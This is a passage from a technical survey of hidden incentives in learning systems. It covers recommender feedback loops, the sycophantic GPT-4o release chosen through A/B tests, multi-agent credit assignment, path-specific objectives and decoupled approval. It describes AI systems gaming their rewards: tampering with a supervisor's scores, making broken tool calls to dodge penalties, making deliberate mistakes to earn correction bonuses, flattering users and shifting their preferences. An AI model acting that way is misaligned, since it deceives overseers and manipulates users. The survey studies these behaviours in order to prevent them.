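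Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learns to predict which article a visitor will click, and the site puts that article at the top. Each time, users of that type become more interested in the article's topic. They also become more or less likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the top article. The network trains only on immediate clicks. In 20 trials, Krueger and colleagues compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps.

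Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. A more accurate recommender might change users more just by showing them what they like, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two groups at equal levels of accuracy. Networks trained with selection produced less change than separately trained networks when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%, which suggests that only strong predictors could exploit the incentive. The site changed its users even without selection, because every recommendation in the simulator changes them. The result depends on the simulator's settings. It held when the site started with a roughly even mix of users, and when users left or returned faster than their interests changed.

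As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If $N$ is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner follows it and gains no advantage when the outer loop compares them.

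In the unit tests, this brought failures down to nearly the level of the plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the changes in users under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the site diverge until they need different recommendations. In the dilemma, by contrast, every copy stays the same game, and the only thing an agent leaves behind is its last action.

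### The horizon of the whole development process

The discount factor in the objective alone doesn't determine how far ahead the whole system optimizes, because tuning, choosing which model to release and retraining on deployment data all act as outer loops, each with its own time scale.

A company that chooses between models with an A/B test runs something close to population-based training. It gives several versions to randomly chosen groups of users, compares the results and releases the winner. In April 2025, OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that OpenAI rated responses to individual prompts during training, while the A/B tests also measured usage patterns. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made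 many candidates and tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to flatter and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

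Training rewarded single responses, but the release decision favoured a model that brought people back the next day. OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Picking one of eight candidates supplies only three bits of information, far too little to build a complex behaviour such as flattery from nothing, but it can favour behaviour that training has already produced for another reason. Such choices add up over successive updates, and OpenAI had made five major ones to GPT-4o in about a year.

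Assigning users a version at random on every visit would be roughly equivalent to context swapping. A version that made people return would then raise the figures for all versions equally. But the company could no longer measure which version keeps its users, and the chatbot's manner would change from one visit to the next.

OpenAI instead moved toward a longer horizon. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) adds that the company watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. A longer horizon counts users' later regret against flattery, but it also rewards habits and attachments that bring people back. A return rate alone doesn't distinguish these from usefulness.

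A reward that scores one reply at a time can also bring in a long horizon if designers choose it for its link to later behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the predicted chance that a user would mark a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in days 8 to 14. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up.

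In a live test, the model with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Heavy optimization also produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Hearts are only correlated with retention, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, so training for hearts may not necessarily make users stay. Han and colleagues also suggest using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. This would put the same signal into both the inner and the outer loop.

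Retraining on deployment data can act as reinforcement learning even when no one defines a reward. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, study language models that learn from earlier models' outputs after users have kept the good ones and discarded the rest. Let $R_i$ be 1 if someone keeps output $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $N_+$ of the $N$ outputs survive. The REINFORCE update is then

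$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i) = \frac{N_+}{N}\left[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,R_i=1} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The discarded outputs contribute zero, and the bracketed term is the ordinary update for imitating the kept ones. Training the model to imitate the outputs users keep therefore moves it in the same direction as rewarding it each time users keep an output. The mixture can also include outputs from older models if they are suitably weighted.

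In one set of experiments, a small model attempted 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, and a program kept only the valid plans for training. After five generations, the model solved 196% more puzzles in two domains and 401% more in the third. Selection accounted for most of the gain in the one domain where the model was also trained on all its plans. There, the fifth generation solved 154 puzzles with selection and 79 without it, compared with 52 for the original model, even though training without selection used 4,017 examples instead of 356.

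A program that checks plans filters outputs much more strictly than the public does, so these numbers are weak evidence of how fast ordinary use would change a model. The result does show that the hidden reward would be whatever makes people keep and share an output. If a programmer keeps code only after it has run for a month without trouble, the reward covers that month, even though the training step is plain imitation. But in the equation, an output's reward depends only on its own survival. Text that made readers less critical of later outputs would get no extra reward for doing so, unless some further selection compared whole lines of models.

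Recommenders have long had a similar cycle. Ie and colleagues describe how YouTube's long-term model learns the value of the policy that produced the last batch of logs. The system then ranks videos by those values, which produces the next batch. They call this a form of policy iteration, which makes retraining part of the learning algorithm.

The cycle is now much faster for some language-model products. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the programming-tool company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and releases a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

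Each step in the cycle affects what the model learns. Cursor at first discarded examples with broken tool calls. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Krueger and colleagues' correlation mechanism could also operate in such a cycle, though Jackson and colleagues report no sign of it. Versions released five hours apart behave similarly, so the users who judge the current version have already adapted to a similar one. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user, and they are adapting the training to feedback that arrives later and covers a completed task.

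## Treating users and agents as independent of one another

Companies train recommenders and chatbots on the responses of many people, but the usual model describes each person separately and so assumes that an action towards one person has no effect on anyone else. Designers who train several agents together often make a similar assumption about the agents.

### What a missing arrow means

A *factored* decision process makes such assumptions visible. It describes the state with several variables and lists, for each one, the few variables that its next value depends on, called its *parents*. If the next values are independent given the present state and action, the transition function factorizes as it did for interest and weather in the news feed:

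$$P(x' \mid x,a) = \prod_i P(x_i' \mid \mathrm{parents}_i, a)$$

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that carries coffee and mail. Six variables, such as the robot's location and whether someone has asked for coffee, make 400 possible states, so the full transition table has 160,000 entries. When the robot only drives round its circuit, each variable depends only on its own previous value, and six tables with 66 entries in total give the same probabilities. If the robot also delivers coffee, some variables depend on others, and the total rises to 118.

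Missing arrows simplify the model, and each one is an assumption that one variable does not directly affect another. As Boutilier, Dean and Hanks explain, this assumption covers only a single step. Driving to the office doesn't fulfil a coffee request in that step, but it puts the robot where it can fulfil the request in the next. To rule out a control incentive, a designer therefore needs there to be no path from the first variable to the second, even an indirect one over several steps.

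Planning algorithms also use the arrows to determine which variables to consider. *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations* (Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt, 2000) describes an algorithm that finds which variables affect expected reward and groups together all states that differ only in the others. If a designer leaves out an arrow by mistake, the planner may ignore a variable altogether.

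Even when the parts of a decision process change independently, its value function may not divide into separate parts. Koller and Parr (2000), in *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs*, note that the value function does not keep the structure of the process, though a sum of functions, each of a few variables, often approximates it well. Boutilier (2000), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describes building a small decision process for each part of the reward and solving each one separately. Merging the resulting policies is then difficult because they may select different actions. A recommender avoids this difficulty because it can choose a different action for each user.

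### One decision process per user

For two users with states $u_1$ and $u_2$, the usual recommender model assumes

$$P(u_1',u_2' \mid u_1,u_2,a_1,a_2) = P(u_1' \mid u_1,a_1)\,P(u_2' \mid u_2,a_2)$$

and adds up their rewards. Under these conditions the total value is also a sum, and the system can choose for each user alone. Ie and colleagues build SlateQ this way, with a state that describes one user and a fixed catalogue of items. The model has no arrow from one user's recommendations to another user's interests.

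This assumption fails when users talk to each other. In the two-day news feed, showing a politics story to a reader with low interest loses 0.2 clicks today and adds 0.4 tomorrow. With $\gamma$ at 0.4, tomorrow's gain is worth only 0.16, so the feed shows local news. Suppose the reader forwards every politics story to a friend who also uses the feed, and the friend's interest rises in the same way. The discounted gain is then 0.32 clicks, which exceeds the 0.2 lost today, so politics becomes the better choice.

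A feed that learns from each reader's record separately will not discover this, because the friend's extra clicks appear in the friend's record, where the learner credits them to the stories the friend saw. The incentive to spread an interest from person to person still exists, but the learner does not detect it.

An A/B test that assigns individual readers to different versions can miss the effect too, because a reader's friend may be using the other version, and the friend's clicks then count toward that version. If the company tests each version on a whole city, most friends will use the same version. Choosing the version with the most clicks then brings back the hidden incentive, much as population-based training did for myopic learners.

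### Creators who respond to recommendations

A fixed catalogue leaves out the people who make the items. *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues, 2021) simulates 50 users and 10 creators, and each creator starts with 20 items. Creators become more satisfied when the system recommends their work and users like it, and less satisfied when the system doesn't recommend it. They make more items when their satisfaction is rising, and they shift towards topics that users liked. Creators leave the platform if their satisfaction falls too low, and no new ones join.

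Their agent, EcoAgent, gives weight $1-\lambda$ to a user's future reward and weight $\lambda$ to the creators' future rewards. Calculating every creator's future for every recommendation would be too expensive on a large platform. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that a creator whom the system passes over reacts in the same way whichever rival took the place. Let $Q^c(a)$ be creator $c$'s future reward after recommendation $a$, $c_a$ the creator of the recommended item, and $Q^c(\text{no})$ the future reward of a creator whom the system passes over. Then

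$$\sum_c Q^c(a) = \big[\,Q^{c_a}(a) - Q^{c_a}(\text{no})\,\big] + \sum_c Q^c(\text{no})$$

The last sum is the same for every recommendation, so the agent can ignore it when choosing, just as it can ignore an exogenous reward. It needs only the part in brackets, the *uplift* that the recommendation gives to one creator. Nobody can observe the same creator both with and without a recommendation, so a neural network predicts both outcomes.

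The simplification leaves out creators' influence on one another. On a real platform, a creator who sees a rival succeed with lurid thumbnails may start making them too, and EcoAgent would receive no penalty for it. Zhan and colleagues suggest studying such effects in future work.

Each simulation ran for 20 steps, and the researchers tested each agent in 50 new environments. In the main setup, each further recommendation adds less to a creator's satisfaction than the one before. EcoAgent therefore favoured creators who were close to leaving, and more of them stayed. With $\lambda$ up to 0.6, creators gained and users lost little. For some values of $\lambda$, users did better than under an agent that ignored creators ($\lambda = 0$). One possible reason is that the $\lambda = 0$ agent credits a recommendation only with the later rewards of the user who received it, although keeping a creator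 also benefits the other 49 users. With $\lambda$ close to 1, users did noticeably worse, but still better than with random recommendations.

The results were different when every recommendation added equally to a creator's satisfaction. One test compared two groups of creators that differed only in how fast their satisfaction rose. EcoAgent gave more recommendations to the group whose satisfaction rose faster, which raised the creators' total reward but left fewer creators on the platform. Because the agent could steer creators, it favoured those who were easiest to satisfy. Zhan and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for the change in a creator's chance of staying instead. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they built the response to recommendations into the simulator, so the results can't show how strong that response is on real platforms.

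### Agents that share a reward

Zhan and colleagues mention that a designer could also model creators as learning agents. Each learner's environment would then contain other learners, whose behaviour changes during training.

*Independent Q-learning* ignores this complication. Each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method may never converge because the other agents' policies keep changing, though it often performs surprisingly well in practice.

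They use two small games in which a pair of agents choose at the same time and receive a joint reward. The names in this table are ours.

| Choices | Rising game | Matching game |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0 | 2 |
| One chooses A, the other B | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose B | 8 | 8 |

Suppose that in the matching game each agent chooses A 90% of the time. With such a partner, choosing A earns 1.9 on average and choosing B earns 1.7. Each agent treats the other's 90% as a fact about the world, like the chance of rain, so both learn to prefer A and get 2 when they could have had 8. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) explains that an independent learner can't distinguish a teammate's experiments from randomness in the environment.

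In longer games, an independent learner can still learn to influence what others do. If a partner with a fixed policy helps whenever the agent signals, the agent can learn to signal, just as it could learn to press a button. But if the partner is also learning, the agent's learning rule doesn't account for how the agent's behaviour changes the partner's policy.

Agents with a joint reward can instead train together and act separately afterwards. The simplest way to train them together is to treat each combination of their actions as a single action, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Sunehag and colleagues also found that one agent often became "lazy". In a football team, for example, a weaker player's shots lower the team's results, so that player may learn to stop shooting and therefore never improve.

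Their method, VDN, gives each agent a value of its own and trains the sum to predict the joint reward:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. After training, each agent picks the action that maximizes its own value, and together these choices also maximize the sum.

The additive form implies that an agent gains the same amount by changing its action whatever its partner does. In the rising game, however, switching from A to B adds 1 if the partner chooses A and 7 if the partner chooses B. If all four combinations are equally common in training, the closest additive fit gives −1.5 for two As, 2.5 for one of each and 6.5 for two Bs. The agents still choose B, but they value the game at 6.5 instead of 8. Rashid and colleagues add an earlier step in which one agent chooses between the rising game and a game that always pays 7. With VDN, the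 agent chooses the game that pays 7 because it undervalues the rising game.

Their own method, QMIX, relaxes the sum to any combination that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

QMIX requires that the team's value never fall when one agent's own value rises. This is enough to ensure that if each agent picks the action it values most, together they pick the best joint action under the learned values. QMIX can represent the rising game exactly. Each agent values A at 0 and B at 1, and a network turns totals of 0, 1 and 2 into rewards of 0, 1 and 8. QMIX therefore finds the reward of 8 in the two-step game. In 14 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, it also won more often on average than VDN and independent learners.

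QMIX can't represent the matching game exactly, because it gives each agent a single ranking of actions, while whether an agent should prefer A or B depends on its partner. It still finds the best pair of actions in that game, but a simplified value function can lead a team away from the best choice in others. Suppose two agents each choose among three actions, and the team earns 10 if both choose A, loses 15 if only one does, and otherwise gets 0. If they try all actions equally often, A averages −6.7 and each of the others averages −5, so agents trained with VDN avoid A. *QTRAN* (2019) reports that VDN failed in a game with three actions per agent, and *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) notes that QMIX's constraint can also keep agents from finding the best joint action.

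### Steering how another agent learns

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduce a method, LOLA, that takes the other agent's training into account. The two agents may have different rewards. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of their policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected total rewards. A naive learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V^1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$, as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

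$$V^1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

where $\Delta\theta_2$ is the learning step it expects the other agent to take and $\eta$ is the size of that step. The step depends on $\theta_1$, so the agent can choose its own behaviour partly for what it will teach the other. With step size $\delta$, the update is approximately

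$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\big)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2$$

A naive learner uses only the part before the plus sign. LOLA adds the part after it, which lets agent 1 steer the other agent's learning. In that part, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1$ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in the other agent's policy, and the mixed derivative measures how agent 1 can alter the direction in which the other agent learns.

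Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each agent remembers only the previous round. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, while the naive pairs averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would get from constant defection. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17.

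A LOLA agent averaged a reward of −1.28 against a naive learner, which averaged −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners did against each other, so steering the other's learning helped both agents in this game. But a LOLA agent pursues only its own reward, and in a different game it might gain by teaching the other agent to do worse.

LOLA also depends on knowing the other agent well. In a game where each agent could avoid harming the other by collecting coins of its own colour, LOLA agents collected their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. The method assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to shape the other but does not adapt to being shaped itself.

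The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What an agent or team can learn to steer | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | At most, how others react within an episode | The others' policies |
| VDN and QMIX | The whole team's present actions | A joint reward and a restricted way of combining values |
| LOLA | The other agent's future policy | How the other agent learns |

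### Language models that train as a team

Researchers now train teams of language models with related methods. In *MAS-OPD* (2026), several agents start as copies of the same model and learn separate roles in writing code and solving mathematics problems. They share a conversation history, so each agent's training examples depend on the current policies of all the others. An agent that changes its style therefore changes what its teammates learn from. A teacher gives each agent feedback on its own words, but this feedback gives the agent no credit for what its teammates go on to learn.

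*LangMARL* (2026), like VDN, trains agents together and lets them act separately, but it assigns credit in words. A central critic reads the full record of an episode and describes what each agent contributed. An optimizer uses these descriptions to revise the agents' policies, which are also written in plain language. The critic's account of cause and effect therefore determines what each agent can learn to steer. If a planner's vague message leads a programmer to make a mistake, and the critic attributes the mistake only to the programmer, the optimizer gets no feedback that would lead it to make the planner's messages clearer.

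If all agents receive the team's final reward, some may contribute nothing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies this free-riding in pairs of models, where one writes notes on a mathematics problem and the other solves it. When the solver would have succeeded alone, a joint reward still gives the note-writer full reward for useless notes. The paper's counterfactual method rewards each agent with the difference between the team's result and the result without that agent, much like EcoAgent's uplift. This explicit credit often improved the pairs' results, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

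That difference also depends on how well the partner performs alone. Suppose the solver gets 60% of problems right alone and 70% with the thinker's notes, so the thinker's average credit is 0.1 per problem. If the solver comes to rely on the notes and its accuracy without them falls to 40%, while its accuracy with them stays at 70%, the thinker's credit rises to 0.3 although the pair performs no better. The thinker would therefore benefit from making the solver dependent. This incentive is absent from an ordinary training step, which treats the solver's policy as fixed. It could appear under a method like LOLA, or under an outer loop that keeps the thinkers with the highest individual credit.

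The same paper also tests assigning credit based on the agents' evaluations of themselves and each other. An agent could then gain reward by influencing a teammate's opinion, so the method constrains these evaluations and gives the actual result more weight.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) trains an initial solver, an inspector and a second solver that continues the work. It adds rewards for accuracy, validity and correction into one number and gives every role that combined reward. It argues that crediting only selected roles would change what training optimizes, since it would ignore some of the decisions that led to the result.

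Crediting every role can also create an unwanted incentive, depending on the reward sizes. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and a successful correction adds 0.3. An initial solver that is right the first time earns 1. If it makes an error that the other two roles fix 90% of the time, it earns 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 on average, so it can learn to make mistakes for them to correct. Giving the correction bonus only to those two roles would remove this incentive, but the initial solver would then have less reason to make its work easy to check.

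## Objectives that remove the incentive to steer chosen variables

Most of the simplifications described so far were made to reduce the compute needed for training, and they remove incentives by accident. A designer can also choose explicitly which variables the agent should have no reason to steer, and build that into the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a general way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*.

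They call part of the state *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. They call the rest *robust*. Political beliefs are delicate, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should promote. Writing a good reward can also be hard for practical or legal reasons. An agent that alters the program computing its reward may remove the penalty for doing so, and the law may forbid deliberately moving the price of an asset.

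### Rewarding effects that bypass the delicate state

A *path-specific objective* gives an action credit only for effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and works out the values that the delicate state $Z$ would take after it. The agent then judges each possible action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward that would follow if the agent took $a$ now and followed policy $\pi$ afterwards, while $Z$ took the values it would have had under $\bar a$. The definition of a control incentive uses this kind of substitution to test for an incentive, whereas here it defines the objective. In the two-day news feed with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a local story as the default, a local story is still worth 0.995. A politics story drops from 1.155 to 0.795 because the calculation keeps tomorrow's interest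 low, so the feed shows local news.

In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way and the agent gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10.

If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, it is held at its present value when the agent compares plans. In that calculation the person is still in the way after the agent barges, so barging gains nothing. The agent takes the long path and gets a reward of 1. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the position held fixed is now the river. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. It sometimes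 barged by accident and then used the open path, and its average reward was 1.43.

A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, since the ordinary agent's plan would then earn −1. The path-specific objective is for cases where nobody can write such a penalty. It also removes fewer incentives than a short horizon does. A feed with $\gamma$ set to 0 ignores every later effect of a story, while a path-specific feed can still learn to build its readers' loyalty if the designer classes loyalty as robust.

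### Choosing the default

The designer has to say how the delicate state would have developed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to do so.

| Default | Value given to the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | The forecast of a simple rule | The designer knows how the variable tends to change |
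| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | The designer can record it and expects little change |

Whichever the designer chooses, the value must not depend on the agent's present action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

Several earlier proposals fit this scheme. The frozen preference model of Everitt and colleagues uses a fixed state, rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original preferences. Context swapping is a looser version of a policy baseline. Regularly updating a frozen model keeps it current, but each update also incorporates whatever side effects the recommender has had so far.

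### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies agents that can tamper with their own feedback. A supervisor considers long-term consequences when scoring each action, so the agent only needs to maximize its current score. But the action may also change the score. In an invented example, an assistant can do its work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever the supervisor enters. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because it receives 10 instead of 1.

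*Decoupled approval* draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, $a$, and asks the supervisor about the other, $k$. It then updates its policy on the recorded score $\tilde d$ for $k$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

If the assistant works half the time and presses the button half the time, the button adds an average of 5 to every score, whichever action the question was about. Working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so working keeps its true lead of 1. In general, if tampering adds $c$ to the score, its contribution to the expected update is

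$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0$$

The two expectations separate because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and the second is always zero. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt class this as a policy baseline whose default is a second sample from the agent's own policy. In a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering, standard agents tampered with their feedback, but the agents that Uesato and colleagues trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well on the task.

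The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all actions equally. A recommender that polarizes a user breaks this assumption because it raises the user's opinion of partisan posts relative to other posts, so the distortion no longer cancels. The supervisor must also know the environment well enough to predict the results of each action.

### Preferences that drift without an incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. In this simulation, population-based training selects among networks, and users grow more interested in any topic the site shows them. The researchers treated users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they considered it fair for a site to win loyalty by serving people well. The outer loop scored each network as if users had default interests. The researchers tried three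 defaults: the users' initial interests, the interests they would develop under random recommendations, and a rule by which each user's favourite topic gains a little at every step.

Over 100 runs, all three defaults reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training. Accuracy was similar, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The default based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Interests still drifted, though, and did so to some extent even when the site picked every article at random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly, which in this simulator speeds up the drift whether or not anything rewards it.

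Removing the incentive to steer a delicate state is enough to protect it only if the state is *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people already think for themselves amid influences from many directions. But if the posts that most interest some users also radicalize them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalize them will still do so. Stability is hard to prove, though a single ordinary policy with bad effects on a variable is enough to show that it is unstable.

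A second difficulty is that no experiment can measure this kind of path-specific effect beyond a single step. Suppose today's story makes a reader more loyal. A more loyal reader clicks more and also spends more time on the site, which changes their political interests. If loyalty is robust and interests are delicate, computing the objective requires the later clicks of a reader who has the loyalty produced by today's story, but the interests they would have developed with the loyalty produced by the default story. An A/B test has no such readers, because each reader sees only one of the two stories, and that story affects both their loyalty and their interests.

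The same difficulty arises whenever the action changes a variable that affects reward through two paths, only one of which the objective counts. In a simulator, the designer can run both versions with the same random events and combine them. For real people, the designer needs a model of how preferences change, and errors in that model become errors in the objective.

### Penalizing changes in preferences

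Path-specific objectives do not penalize side effects. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* describes a method that does. The method first trains a neural network on past recommendation slates and clicks to predict each user's next preferences, given an assumed rule for how preferences determine choices. A designer can then feed the network its own simulated choices to forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender that has not been deployed.

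The forecasts are then compared with "safe shifts", changes that the designer is willing to trust. The paper uses two rough candidates: the user's initial preferences $u_0$, which do not shift at all, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would develop under random recommendations. If $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's actual preferences under the recommender and $x_t$ is the item the user picks, the penalized objective adds up

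$$x_t^{\top} u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1\, x_t^{\top} u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{rnd}}$$

Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are weights. The recommender loses reward if it changes people so that they enjoy things they would originally have disliked.

The table gives average totals for simulated users when the recommender trained directly on them. "Long-horizon" means reinforcement learning over the whole session.

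| Value of chosen items, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they enjoyed items that were worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss the paper calls slight. The penalized recommenders have higher sums partly because the sum, with equal weights, is exactly what they were trained to maximize.

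In practice, a company would have to train and evaluate with the learned model of its users. When the researchers did this, the penalized recommender still scored higher. But the model was least accurate for the unpenalized recommender, which moved users furthest from their initial preferences. The model's estimate of that recommender's sum was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52.

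The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences make more predictable choices, which gives a recommender a reason to push people towards those preferences. Real users may not create this incentive, or may create different ones. The penalty is also cautious by design, so it applies whether a recommender introduces someone to a kind of music they come to love or draws them into conspiracy theories.

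### Whose preferences count

Choosing a default or a safe shift also means choosing which version of a person the system should serve. Carroll and colleagues study that choice with a *dynamic reward* Markov decision process, which adds a cognitive state $\theta$, covering the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the ordinary state $s$. The system's action $a$ can change both states, according to $P(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another.

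In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure earns the system −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. A system that maximizes total reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Serving Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if the designer learns them before he starts believing in conspiracies. If he already believes in them, the best policy under this objective is to keep him that way, and to draw him back if he happens to recover. A frozen preference model carries the same risk. Retraining it may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy content.

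A system that follows a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change the person. Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. A system that follows his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence, but a path-specific objective with fixed preferences would allow the influence as a side effect.

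They compare eight objectives, each with a different answer to the question of whose preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people in |
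| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, with influence forbidden | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
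| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

Path-specific objectives and the preference-shift penalty are closest to the natural shifts reward. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts a policy only if every reward function rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the accepted policies, it looks for one that no other can improve on under one reward function without doing worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction is accepted, because his two selves disagree about every other policy.

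Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution. They point out that the same mathematical example can describe welcome influence with a different story around it, so the formal structure alone doesn't determine which preferences should count. The designer has to make that judgement for each application, and it is better to make it openly than to leave it to whatever the training data happened to record.

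### MONA: foresight from an overseer

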